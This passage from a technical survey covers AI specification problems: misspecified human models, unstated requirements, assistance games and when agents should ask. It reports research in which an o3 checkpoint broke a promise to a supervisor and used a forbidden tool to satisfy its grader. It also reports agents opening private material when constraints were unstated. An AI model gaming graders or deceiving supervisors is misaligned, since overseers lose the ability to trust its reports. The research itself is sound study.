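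An error in *β*, the reliability of people's choices, is less serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that a program with the wrong *β* still learns the right order of preference if it knows the person's whole policy. But with only three trips to learn from, as in the earlier cart calculation, a wrong *β* can make an engineer confident too soon. The theory in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies to any algorithm that uses a given model of behaviour, so a better algorithm cannot make up for a bad model.

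Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward, but they had to construct a person whose oddities occurred at exactly the recorded actions. Under stronger assumptions, they proved a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

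*D* is the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's actual behaviour, and *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the gap halves the limit, so work on better models of people should be worthwhile.

They tested this on a game in which players land a spacecraft. The ten players often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers made their model behave more like these players, the inferred reward became more accurate. The test was fairly easy, because the program had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

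The two groups disagree mainly about which assumptions are reasonable. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is usually false. It is false for the cart, where a wide range of door penalties fits the trips almost equally well.

### Drivers who roll past stop signs

Operators also do not always do what they should. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, and a policy that copies them will do the same. A program that infers their goals will rate a full stop as not worth the delay, and one that searches for rules may find none about stopping. The noisy-choice model does not help, because these drivers all make the same mistake.

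US authorities treated this behaviour in a car as grounds for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" feature in the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which let cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every road at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. The feature worked only if the owner had turned it on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

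Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020. In January 2022, it met twice with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and then decided to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. In its *Important Safety Recall* letter, Tesla told owners that the cars had a safety defect.

The recall report describes the rolling stop as a feature Tesla designed, and does not mention learning from drivers. But the conditions for using it resemble those in which a fairly careful driver might roll through a stop sign, so a system that had learned this habit perfectly would probably have had the same defect.

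Even if the drivers are right and the rule is too strict for an empty junction, a carmaker cannot change the rule by copying people who break it. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature, but collisions are rare, so their absence over 15 months in a limited test is weak evidence of safety.

### Four checks

An engineer can test an explanation by looking for a result that would count against it. Suppose the program has inferred that the drivers avoid A because of the fire door.

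| Check | What the engineer does | Result that would reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Change the setting | Moves the fire door away from A | Drivers who know about the move still take B |
| Compare operators | Compares drivers who had different trainers | Only one trainer's pupils avoid A |
| Ask about one contrast | Asks, "Would you take A if the door weren't there?" | Drivers say no |
| Hold out unusual cases | Tests the program on days when B was blocked | The program predicts ordinary days well but these days badly |

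Changing the setting is the most direct check. With the door gone and *β* = 1, drivers who care only about time and the door should take A on 88 per cent of trips. Three trips in a row along B would have about a 1 in 600 chance, so the engineer could soon reject the explanation. But drivers may need a week or two to drop an old habit, so the early trips could be misleading. This check can also expose faulty causal rules in a copied policy, such as an autopilot's rule of setting thrust by airspeed.

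Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied when a change of this kind is necessary. Suppose an option succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a user notices only three-quarters of the successes. The option then seems to succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an accurate user whose option really does succeed that often. In simulations, programs given up to 800 choices could not distinguish the two users better than chance. A program that was also given the results could, so it helps to record how long each trip really took as well as the route.

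Biechy and colleagues also simulated users with confirmation bias, who tend to overlook failures of an option they already believe in. After 16 forced failures in a row, an accurate user had usually given up on the option, while a biased user had not. Forced failures did not help identify a user who simply missed some successes, so the change has to suit the suspected error. Biechy and colleagues warn that so many failures would be far too disruptive for real people, and that nobody should fabricate results. The engineer should therefore actually move the door, or try the change in an openly simulated factory, rather than lie to the drivers.

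Some errors persist in every setting. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but he may be addicted or in denial. They mention the suggestion that people's choices are a better guide to their values after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. For example, cart drivers could try route A for a week before saying which route they prefer.

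Comparing operators works best when they learned the job separately. If only one trainer's pupils avoid A, the engineer shouldn't assume that avoiding it is just a habit, because that trainer may be the only one who knows about the fire inspector's complaint. Operators may all share a bad habit, as drivers may all roll past stop signs, so the engineer should also compare their behaviour with an outside standard, such as traffic law or the fire inspector's rules.

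A question about one contrast is easier to answer than "Why do you take B?" because it changes only one fact about a familiar situation. The engineer should choose a contrast for which the explanations predict different answers. If drivers answered "7 minutes" to "How long does A take?", the engineer would quickly discover the wrong belief. As with any self-report, the engineer should check the answer against what the drivers do.

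The engineer has to set unusual cases aside deliberately. Suppose B was blocked on 5 of 500 recorded days. A program that always predicts B is right on 99 per cent of days, and a random test sample of 50 days has a 59 per cent chance of containing none of the blocked days. The engineer should keep all five out of the training data and score them separately. After the test, the program can learn from them too.

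A failed check does not show which explanation is right, and the right one may not be on the engineer's list. A language model could suggest other possibilities, but the drivers are worth asking first. The engineer can show them the day when the program chose the wrong route and ask what it missed, much as McDermott showed R1's faulty configurations to the experts.

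## Using a language model's general knowledge to fill gaps

A language model can suggest reasons drivers avoid route A without any data from the factory, because people have written a great deal about fire doors, delivery desks and workplace habits. Developers first train the model to predict how pieces of human writing continue. To predict a safety manual or a complaint about a blocked exit, the model has to learn what people ordinarily expect. Further training on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to meet many of these expectations, such as that a party invitation needs a date, even when a user doesn't mention them.

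General knowledge can add explanations to the cart engineer's list, such as the signature, and suggest how likely each one is before anyone watches a trip. In the earlier calculation, the engineer gave the fire door a 10 per cent chance, and one trip along B raised this to 46 per cent. If the engineer had started at 50 per cent, the same trip would have raised the chance to 88 per cent. But a starting figure taken from general knowledge would be based on factories in general, and this factory may be unusual.

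### How often models meet unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how many gaps a model fills by itself. They studied three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o collected possible requirements from published prompts, from ways the task could go wrong, and from mistakes in smaller models' answers.
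2. Three people marked the requirements they considered important. The researchers kept 20 for each task, 60 in all, each chosen by at least one person.
3. For each requirement, they set up an automatic check, which was either a short program or a language model acting as judge. The judges agreed with people 95.6 per cent of the time.
4. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts.

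Leaving a requirement out of these prompts lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini by 22.6 per cent on average. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement in at least 98 per cent of its answers. The share of such cases rose to 70.7 per cent for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, which apply to many kinds of writing. It fell to 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather, which matter only in some situations.

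GPT-4o generated the requirements, so the list probably left out any that a language model would not generate. The 41.1 per cent figure may therefore be too high for an ordinary workplace, although including requirements that smaller models had failed to meet would have lowered it.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama and found that accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no test to detect the change.

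### Choosing what to state

Stating every requirement would remove the gaps, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 requirements, accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also dropped others for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 per cent.

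*Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured how many rules a model can follow at once. Each rule replaced one word in a meaningless text, and the rules could not conflict. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Newer models can probably follow more.

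Yang and colleagues therefore had a program choose which requirements to state. It treated each requirement as a switch, *r*, set to 1 if the prompt stated it and 0 if not, and searched for

*r*\* = the setting of all the switches that maximises *f*(*r*)

where *f* is the average accuracy on all 20 requirements, including those the prompt left out. There are more than half a million ways to choose from 19 requirements, and the program could try only nine prompts in each search. It was tested on Llama 3.3:

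| Task | Accuracy with 19 stated | Accuracy with the chosen ones stated | Prompt length in tokens (pieces of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 77.3% | 342, then 187 |
| Advising travellers | 80.3% | 81.0% | 299, then 170 |
| Describing products | 83.5% | 92.2% | 303, then 147 |

Most of the improvement came from product descriptions, and the other two gains could be due to chance. Still, the prompts became more than 40 per cent shorter without loss of accuracy.

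A correct detail in a prompt can make a model's answer worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 47 programming problems that models solved better after the researchers removed details. In some, a stated limit on the input had led the model to attempt a faster method, which it got wrong. Without the limit, the model used a general method that worked.

### Newer measurements

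Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models, but newer tests cover related questions.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 75 tasks from real research projects, giving them each project's files as they stood at the time. A model passed a task only if it met every item on a checklist. Three of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3, passed about 69 per cent of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested result and general professional norms. When it also covered the project's earlier decisions and the contents of its files, they passed 40.0, 31.6 and 28.4 per cent. One model, asked to repair a program, kept the name of the original method but replaced its central calculation with a simpler one.

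Pass rates were bound to fall somewhat, because a longer checklist is harder to pass. But the three models scored almost the same before the extra items were added and up to 11.6 points apart afterwards, so the extra items revealed a real difference. The agents also had access to this information, since their instructions summarised the earlier decisions and they could read the files. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed 66.2 per cent of tasks on the full checklist.

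General knowledge sometimes helps an agent mainly by suggesting what to check. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests in a simulated phone. In one request, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones so they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. An agent that knows about stereo sound should realise that each person would hear only one channel, and switch to mono. It also has to check the phone's settings, because the user's sound balance is set heavily to one side.

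GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so this score is a poor measure of how often agents fail at everyday requests. Comparing versions is more informative. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 per cent. A newer model may therefore be worse at meeting unstated requirements, as Yang and colleagues also found.

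### What general knowledge cannot supply

The clearest limit of a language model's general knowledge is that it lacks local facts. Its training text won't mention the desk on route B where somebody signs for the parts unless the factory has published something about it. The model may suggest that a signature might be required, but only the factory's people or records can confirm it.

A model also cannot infer one particular person's preferences from general knowledge. It may correctly predict that most travellers like aisle seats on long flights, but not whether this traveller does. And if the operator has not yet made a choice, there is no answer to predict. For example, when a grandmother phones at bedtime, a model can predict what most parents would tell the babysitter to do, but these parents still have to decide what they want.

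*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that leaving requirements out of prompts caused large drops in performance, and that these drops were hard to reduce without the user's own knowledge. Guidelines telling users what to include raised performance by 15 to 82 per cent on average.

Models often give no sign that a task description is incomplete. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers had models write ten programs for each of a set of incomplete task descriptions. On 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs did the same thing. Agreement among a model's answers may therefore mean only that it makes the same assumption each time.

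### Learning from a user's records

Email, calendars and browsing history can supply some of the missing local facts and preferences. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads such records and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score. Given a wedding invitation, it might write that the user is invited to the wedding (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). As new records arrive, it retrieves related statements and revises them.

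Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76 per cent as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers also measured whether the confidence scores were reliable, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, while a version that could not retrieve older statements scored 0.36. The two were about equally accurate, so retrieval mainly made the confidence values more reliable. Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that acts on its guesses.

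The system had a filter to remove information the user would not expect it to keep, but participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as breaches of their privacy. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Those friends had not agreed to this, and a user cannot consent for them. Another participant found that the system had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests. Anyone who can email a user may therefore be able to change what an assistant infers about that user.

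General knowledge also helps a language model interpret records of behaviour, for example by distinguishing clicks that show a taste in films from clicks on cookie notices. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tested whether a program could find a user's preferences by counting their most frequent actions in a web browser. The program was right only 6.9 per cent of the time on simpler questions and 13.2 per cent on those with several steps, because people mostly click on search buttons, menus and cookie notices. When researchers told it what type of preference to look for, it was right 86.0 and 77.6 per cent of the time, respectively.

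Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, distinguished details that a user's records can reveal from details that only the user knows. They wrote 130 incomplete requests for a simulated phone whose owner had a history of 3,051 events. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations reveal the restaurant, but only the user knows how many people are coming. The model Qwen3.8-27B got 35 per cent of the recorded details right without seeing any of the history, and 63 per cent right when given the 50 most relevant events. Giving it the full history brought no further improvement. Its score on details that only the user knew hardly changed, and with more history it asked the user for fewer of them.

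Old records can also mislead. Agents did worse when the user had recently switched from window seats to aisle seats, or when the request departed from an old habit. A factory's delivery log can mislead in the same way, since years of trips along B may reflect a rule that managers dropped last month.

### Whether language models dissolve the specification problem

Older arguments about AI risk often described a machine that follows an instruction without understanding what the person meant. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the example of the broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, imagined someone wishing for their mother to be out of a burning building, without saying that she should be alive and unhurt.

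Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic, because it usually does what people intend rather than what they literally say. The argument separates three things:

1. Understanding: the system has an accurate picture of what people value, but might lie about it or say nothing.
2. Identification: people can ask the system how good an outcome is and get an answer they can use.
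3. Motivation: the system acts on those values.

Barnett argued that MIRI had presented identifying human values as a hard problem in its own right, because they are so complicated, and that GPT-4 was already approaching an ordinary person's ability to do this. Engineers could then use a model's answers as the objective for another system. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack understanding of human values, and did not claim that GPT-4 had the right motivation.

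Yudkowsky replied that predicting human approval had never seemed a hard problem for a superintelligence. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to instil as a motivation, and that a system may be able to describe them accurately and still not pursue them.

Other commenters argued over how much an accurate description helps. One summarised Barnett's position as a very short program that asks GPT what is good. A critic objected that a program could be just as short if it dialled a random phone number and asked whoever answered. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison is not quite fair, because a stranger lacks the context and is too slow to consult on every decision. A language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions.

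The dispute was partly about what MIRI had said and partly about what "human values" means. GPT-4 can report what people say they value today much more easily than what they would value after long reflection.

Barnett seems to have been largely right about ordinary requirements. An engineer who asks a current model to plan a delivery rarely has to add "don't flood the room". But using a model's judgement as an objective brings back the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, in which a strong optimiser sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out. A judge that is only as good as an ordinary person will overlook some things. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted whether this would survive in much more powerful systems, in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

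### Knowing a requirement and acting on it

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour why a model meets a requirement. Developers train models partly by using an automatic grader to score the models' work. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too:

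1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs that tool to finish.
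4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate when the grader wants completion − rate when the grader wants honesty

A model that followed the leadership's preferences would have a negative gap, because the leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. Training on only one belief would be less informative, since a model told that its grader likes something may infer that users like it too.

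*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted completion and 24 per cent when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points.

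In one hand-picked transcript, the late version's reasoning included the requirement that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure, whatever the result. The reasoning then turned to the grader, which it expected to run tests that an honest refusal would fail. The late version made the promise and used the tool anyway. Since its reasoning already included the requirement, explaining it again would probably not have helped.

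These versions of o3 were never released, and safety training might have changed the result. The trend was also weaker on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues separately tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the correct authority, but had trouble with a model trained to please users.

The finding matters especially for unstated requirements. Developers can only build a grader to check requirements they have thought of, so it probably doesn't check unstated ones. A model that mainly optimizes for its score has little incentive to meet those, however accurately it can predict what people want.

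Leaving a rule unstated can cause harm even when the rule is common knowledge. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), researchers removed the constraints from the instructions of an agent that contacted people for a firm, but kept its model, data and obligations the same. Only 14 people were eligible. In the worst run, the agent contacted 220 people, of whom 131 had given no demonstrable consent. Current models can explain why consent matters, so a lack of knowledge probably didn't cause the agent to contact them.

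*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents also complied less well when their constraints were unclear. It advises users to state which data an agent may open, what it may do and which changes need approval, rather than rely on the agent to infer these limits from the goal. *AM-Bench* did not test this advice, but it fits the evidence on prompts, which suggests keeping instructions few and using them for what matters most. The cart's operators should write down "never pass the fire door" even if a language model would guess it, and let the model decide how to format the delivery report.

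## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

Operators can write down "never pass the fire door" only if they think of it. If a requirement stays unwritten, the cart can at best estimate its probability from the drivers' trips or from general knowledge. It can then act on its best guess, ask somebody, or hold back by waiting or doing something acceptable whichever guess is right.

### The cart's choice

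Let *p* be the probability that passing the fire door counts as 5 extra minutes, and suppose that asking a driver takes half a minute. The driver knows the answer, so after asking, the cart takes B (6 minutes) if the door matters and A (4 minutes) if it doesn't. The expected costs in minutes are:

- Route A: 4 + 5*p*
- Route B: 6
- Asking first: 0.5 + 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4.5 + 2*p*

The table uses three probabilities from the earlier Bayesian calculation: the engineer's starting estimate, and the estimates after one and three trips along B.

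| *p* | Route A | Route B | Asking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.7 | Take A |
| 0.46 | 6.3 | 6 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 8.9 | 6 | 6.5 | Take B |

Asking is best when *p* is between about 17 and 75 per cent. Outside that range, the answer would probably not change the cart's route.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general rule:

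value of a question = average best result after hearing the answer − best average result without it

At 46 per cent, the cart's best choice without asking takes 6 minutes. If asking took no time, an answer would lower that to 4.9 minutes. The answer therefore saves 1.1 minutes, about twice the time it takes to ask. At 98 per cent, it saves about two seconds.

The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If passing the door counts as 500 minutes, then at *p* = 0.01 the average total is 9 minutes for route A, 6 for B and 4.5 for asking. Asking is better than A once *p* exceeds 0.1 per cent, so the cart should still ask when there is a 99 per cent chance that the door doesn't matter.

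These results also depend on the circumstances. If the answer will hold for future trips, the cart should ask even at 10 per cent, because by the second trip the benefit makes up for the time spent asking. If the nearest driver is ten minutes away, the cart should hold back and take B at 46 per cent. If a delivery blocks B, asking whether the 5-minute penalty applies doesn't help, because A is no worse than C even with the penalty. The cart would have to ask how bad passing the door would be.

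### Assistance games

The cart's calculation treats asking as a separate step before the task. An *assistance game* combines learning what a person wants with acting on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward, although only the person can see the parameters *θ* that determine it. For the cart, *θ* could be the penalty for passing the door. Both players try to maximise

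*J* = average of Σ*ₜ* *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *r*ₜ; *θ*)

where *s* is the situation, *h* and *r* are the person's and the robot's actions, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The person can act on *θ*, while the robot can use only what it has observed so far. It therefore has a reason to learn about *θ* whenever the improvement is worth the time, whether it learns from an answer, a correction or the way the person works.

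*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with training a model on people's ratings. Raters can be fooled, so a model can earn a high rating for work that only looks good. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the model gains nothing by deceiving them.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems, typically with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a player build a house but can't see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

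A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts at building were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant uses one neural network to predict the player's next actions and the likely rewards, and then searches through possible moves. A simulated player working alone completed 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. Together, the player and the assistant completed 79.8 per cent, and the player needed 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. After the player removed a single block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

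The assistant could only move, wait, and place or break blocks, so it couldn't ask a question in words. Two features also made the task easier than learning requirements that people can't state. Every possible goal was an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant could represent whatever the player wanted. During training, the simulator had the plan and used it to calculate the reward, which isn't possible when nobody has stated the requirement.

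*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes efficient methods by which a person and an assistant who play these games repeatedly can learn to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score in the long run. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for a class of games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step. The cart's problem roughly fits this class if a single answer from a driver settles it.

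### When to depart from an order

An order is also evidence of what a person wants, and a robot has to decide how literally to take it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot chooses an action. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a worse order than they could have, as in the noisy-choice model. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far. Its *autonomy advantage* is

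Δ = average of (reward for the robot's action − reward for following the order)

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its best average estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. After a hundred orders, for example, the robot may know the person well enough to recognise the next order as a mistake. If the person makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more over simply obeying, but it takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are less reliable evidence.

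The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose B is open, but a driver has just seen an oil spill there and tells the cart to take C. The cart's model contains only travel time and the fire door, and no penalty for the door could make C, which takes 9 minutes, better than B, which takes 6. The cart therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes B. Milli and colleagues showed that this kind of robot can never follow an order that nothing in its model could justify.

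They also tested what happens when the robot's list of features is wrong. A robot whose list left out something the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than one that always obeyed. Engineers are therefore safer listing too many features than too few.

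A robot can also treat a puzzling order as evidence that the person has a reason it doesn't know about. Suppose the cart's engineer assigns a 10 per cent probability to the driver having some unlisted reason to take C, and a driver with such a reason orders C 95 per cent of the time. A driver without one would order C by mistake at most 5 per cent of the time. An order to take C then raises the probability of an unlisted reason to about 70 per cent, so the cart should obey. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

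Their robot could only obey or disobey, but a cart that can also speak has the better option of asking whether something is wrong with B.

### How research agents handle vague questions

Current agents often do not ask when a request is incomplete. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for documents over many steps and write a long report with citations. They first examined how three junior researchers rephrased questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. The missing information included the question's scope, such as a period or population, in 45 per cent of these cases, a technical term in 37 per cent and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent.

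Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. When all the details were removed, scores for meeting the original need fell by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the test. The accuracy of the citations did not change significantly, so a reader who checked only the sources would have had little reason to suspect a problem. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, one agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

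On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13 to 18 per cent of the time, while the two agents trained specifically for research asked at most 2 per cent of the time. In most cases, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Some stated an assumption and carried on, but their scores usually fell even further than those of agents that noticed nothing. Stating assumptions may not be the cause, because agents may notice a gap mainly when the question is especially unclear.

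The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since nobody could recover every missing detail from a vague question. The public version of one agent also treated each question as a new conversation, so asking for more information would have been useless. But a long report on the wrong subject wastes more of the reader's time than a short clarifying question would.

### What happens when the constraints are missing

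*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, compares kinds of missing information. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and scheduling meetings, and includes seven versions of each. One version has complete instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

They tested five models, each with four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tool use. Each of the 20 combinations attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the full instructions.

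| What was wrong with the instructions | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked a question | Estimated gain from asking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
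| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

Agents mostly failed to finish when they were not given a goal or context. When they were not told the constraints, they finished as often as before, but compliance fell from 98.7 to 4.7 per cent, and every completed run broke at least one constraint. The finished work may not reveal these violations. On one task, a model produced identical reports in all twelve runs that the researchers compared, although it had opened private material in some of them.

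The agents received no replies to their questions, so the researchers had to estimate how much asking could have helped. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. With constraints missing, 4.9 per cent of runs included a question, and the matching complete runs succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time:

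0.049 × 0.648 = 0.032, or about 3 points

By the same method, success would have risen from zero to 76.5 per cent if every run had included a question. The estimated gain was small because the agents rarely asked.

Even the estimate of 3 points may be too high, because it assumes that the answer supplied all the missing information and ignores any constraint the agent broke before asking. However, the test may have discouraged questions, since at least one harness ran in a non-interactive mode. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3 per cent of runs with one harness and 3.0 per cent with another, averaged over the six incomplete versions. A model's tendency to ask therefore depends partly on the software around it, which developers can change without retraining the model.

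### How fair the test was

The agents almost always followed the constraints when the instructions stated them. The researchers still scored the agents on these constraints when the instructions left them out, so the 4.7 per cent figure does not show that agents ignore rules.

The missing-constraint instructions sometimes encouraged the action that the omitted rule had prohibited. In the complete version of a meeting-scheduling task, the instructions prohibited opening certain profiles and "validation packets", and the description of one tool warned that it exposed protected credentials. The other version removed the prohibition and the warning, and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful before finishing. A careful human assistant might well have opened the packet too. The researchers also placed tempting tools in every task, whereas an ordinary office may offer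 fewer opportunities to break an unstated rule.

Because the agents received no replies, an agent that stopped to ask about a missing goal counted as failing to complete the task, even if asking was right. For one combination of model and harness, about half of the compliant but unfinished runs with missing goals included a request for clarification. Sensible requests like these partly explain the low completion rates for missing goals.

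Despite these problems, the comparison between missing goals and missing constraints is informative, because the agents were the same and never received an answer in either case. They asked more than six times as often when the goal was missing as when a constraint was.

### Training systems to ask better questions

Developers can train models to ask more useful questions by measuring whether the answers improve the result. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the user's deadline helps to choose between them, whereas asking which airline the user prefers only reveals something about the user.

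Their method starts from one point in a conversation and runs it forward in two ways. In one, the model asks a particular question first, and in the other, it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question *z* at that point *h* is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = average result after asking *z* − average result from carrying on

The researchers train a small program to predict this value and use the same results to train the model to choose questions and act on the answers. They remeasure the value throughout training, because a question that helps a weak model may be unnecessary once the model has improved.

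With a small open model and simulated users, the method did better than every alternative on all ten tests. On travel planning, it scored 63.7 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for the next best method. But on requests with missing information, it answered 48.4 per cent correctly and cleared up every missing point in only 34.9 per cent, so some answers were evidently right by luck or good guessing.

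Pranav M R and colleagues removed details from full descriptions of photographs, trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user, and tested it on people. When the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 78.2 per cent of them, compared with 27.7 per cent before training. Training made almost no difference when it could ask nothing, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guesses.

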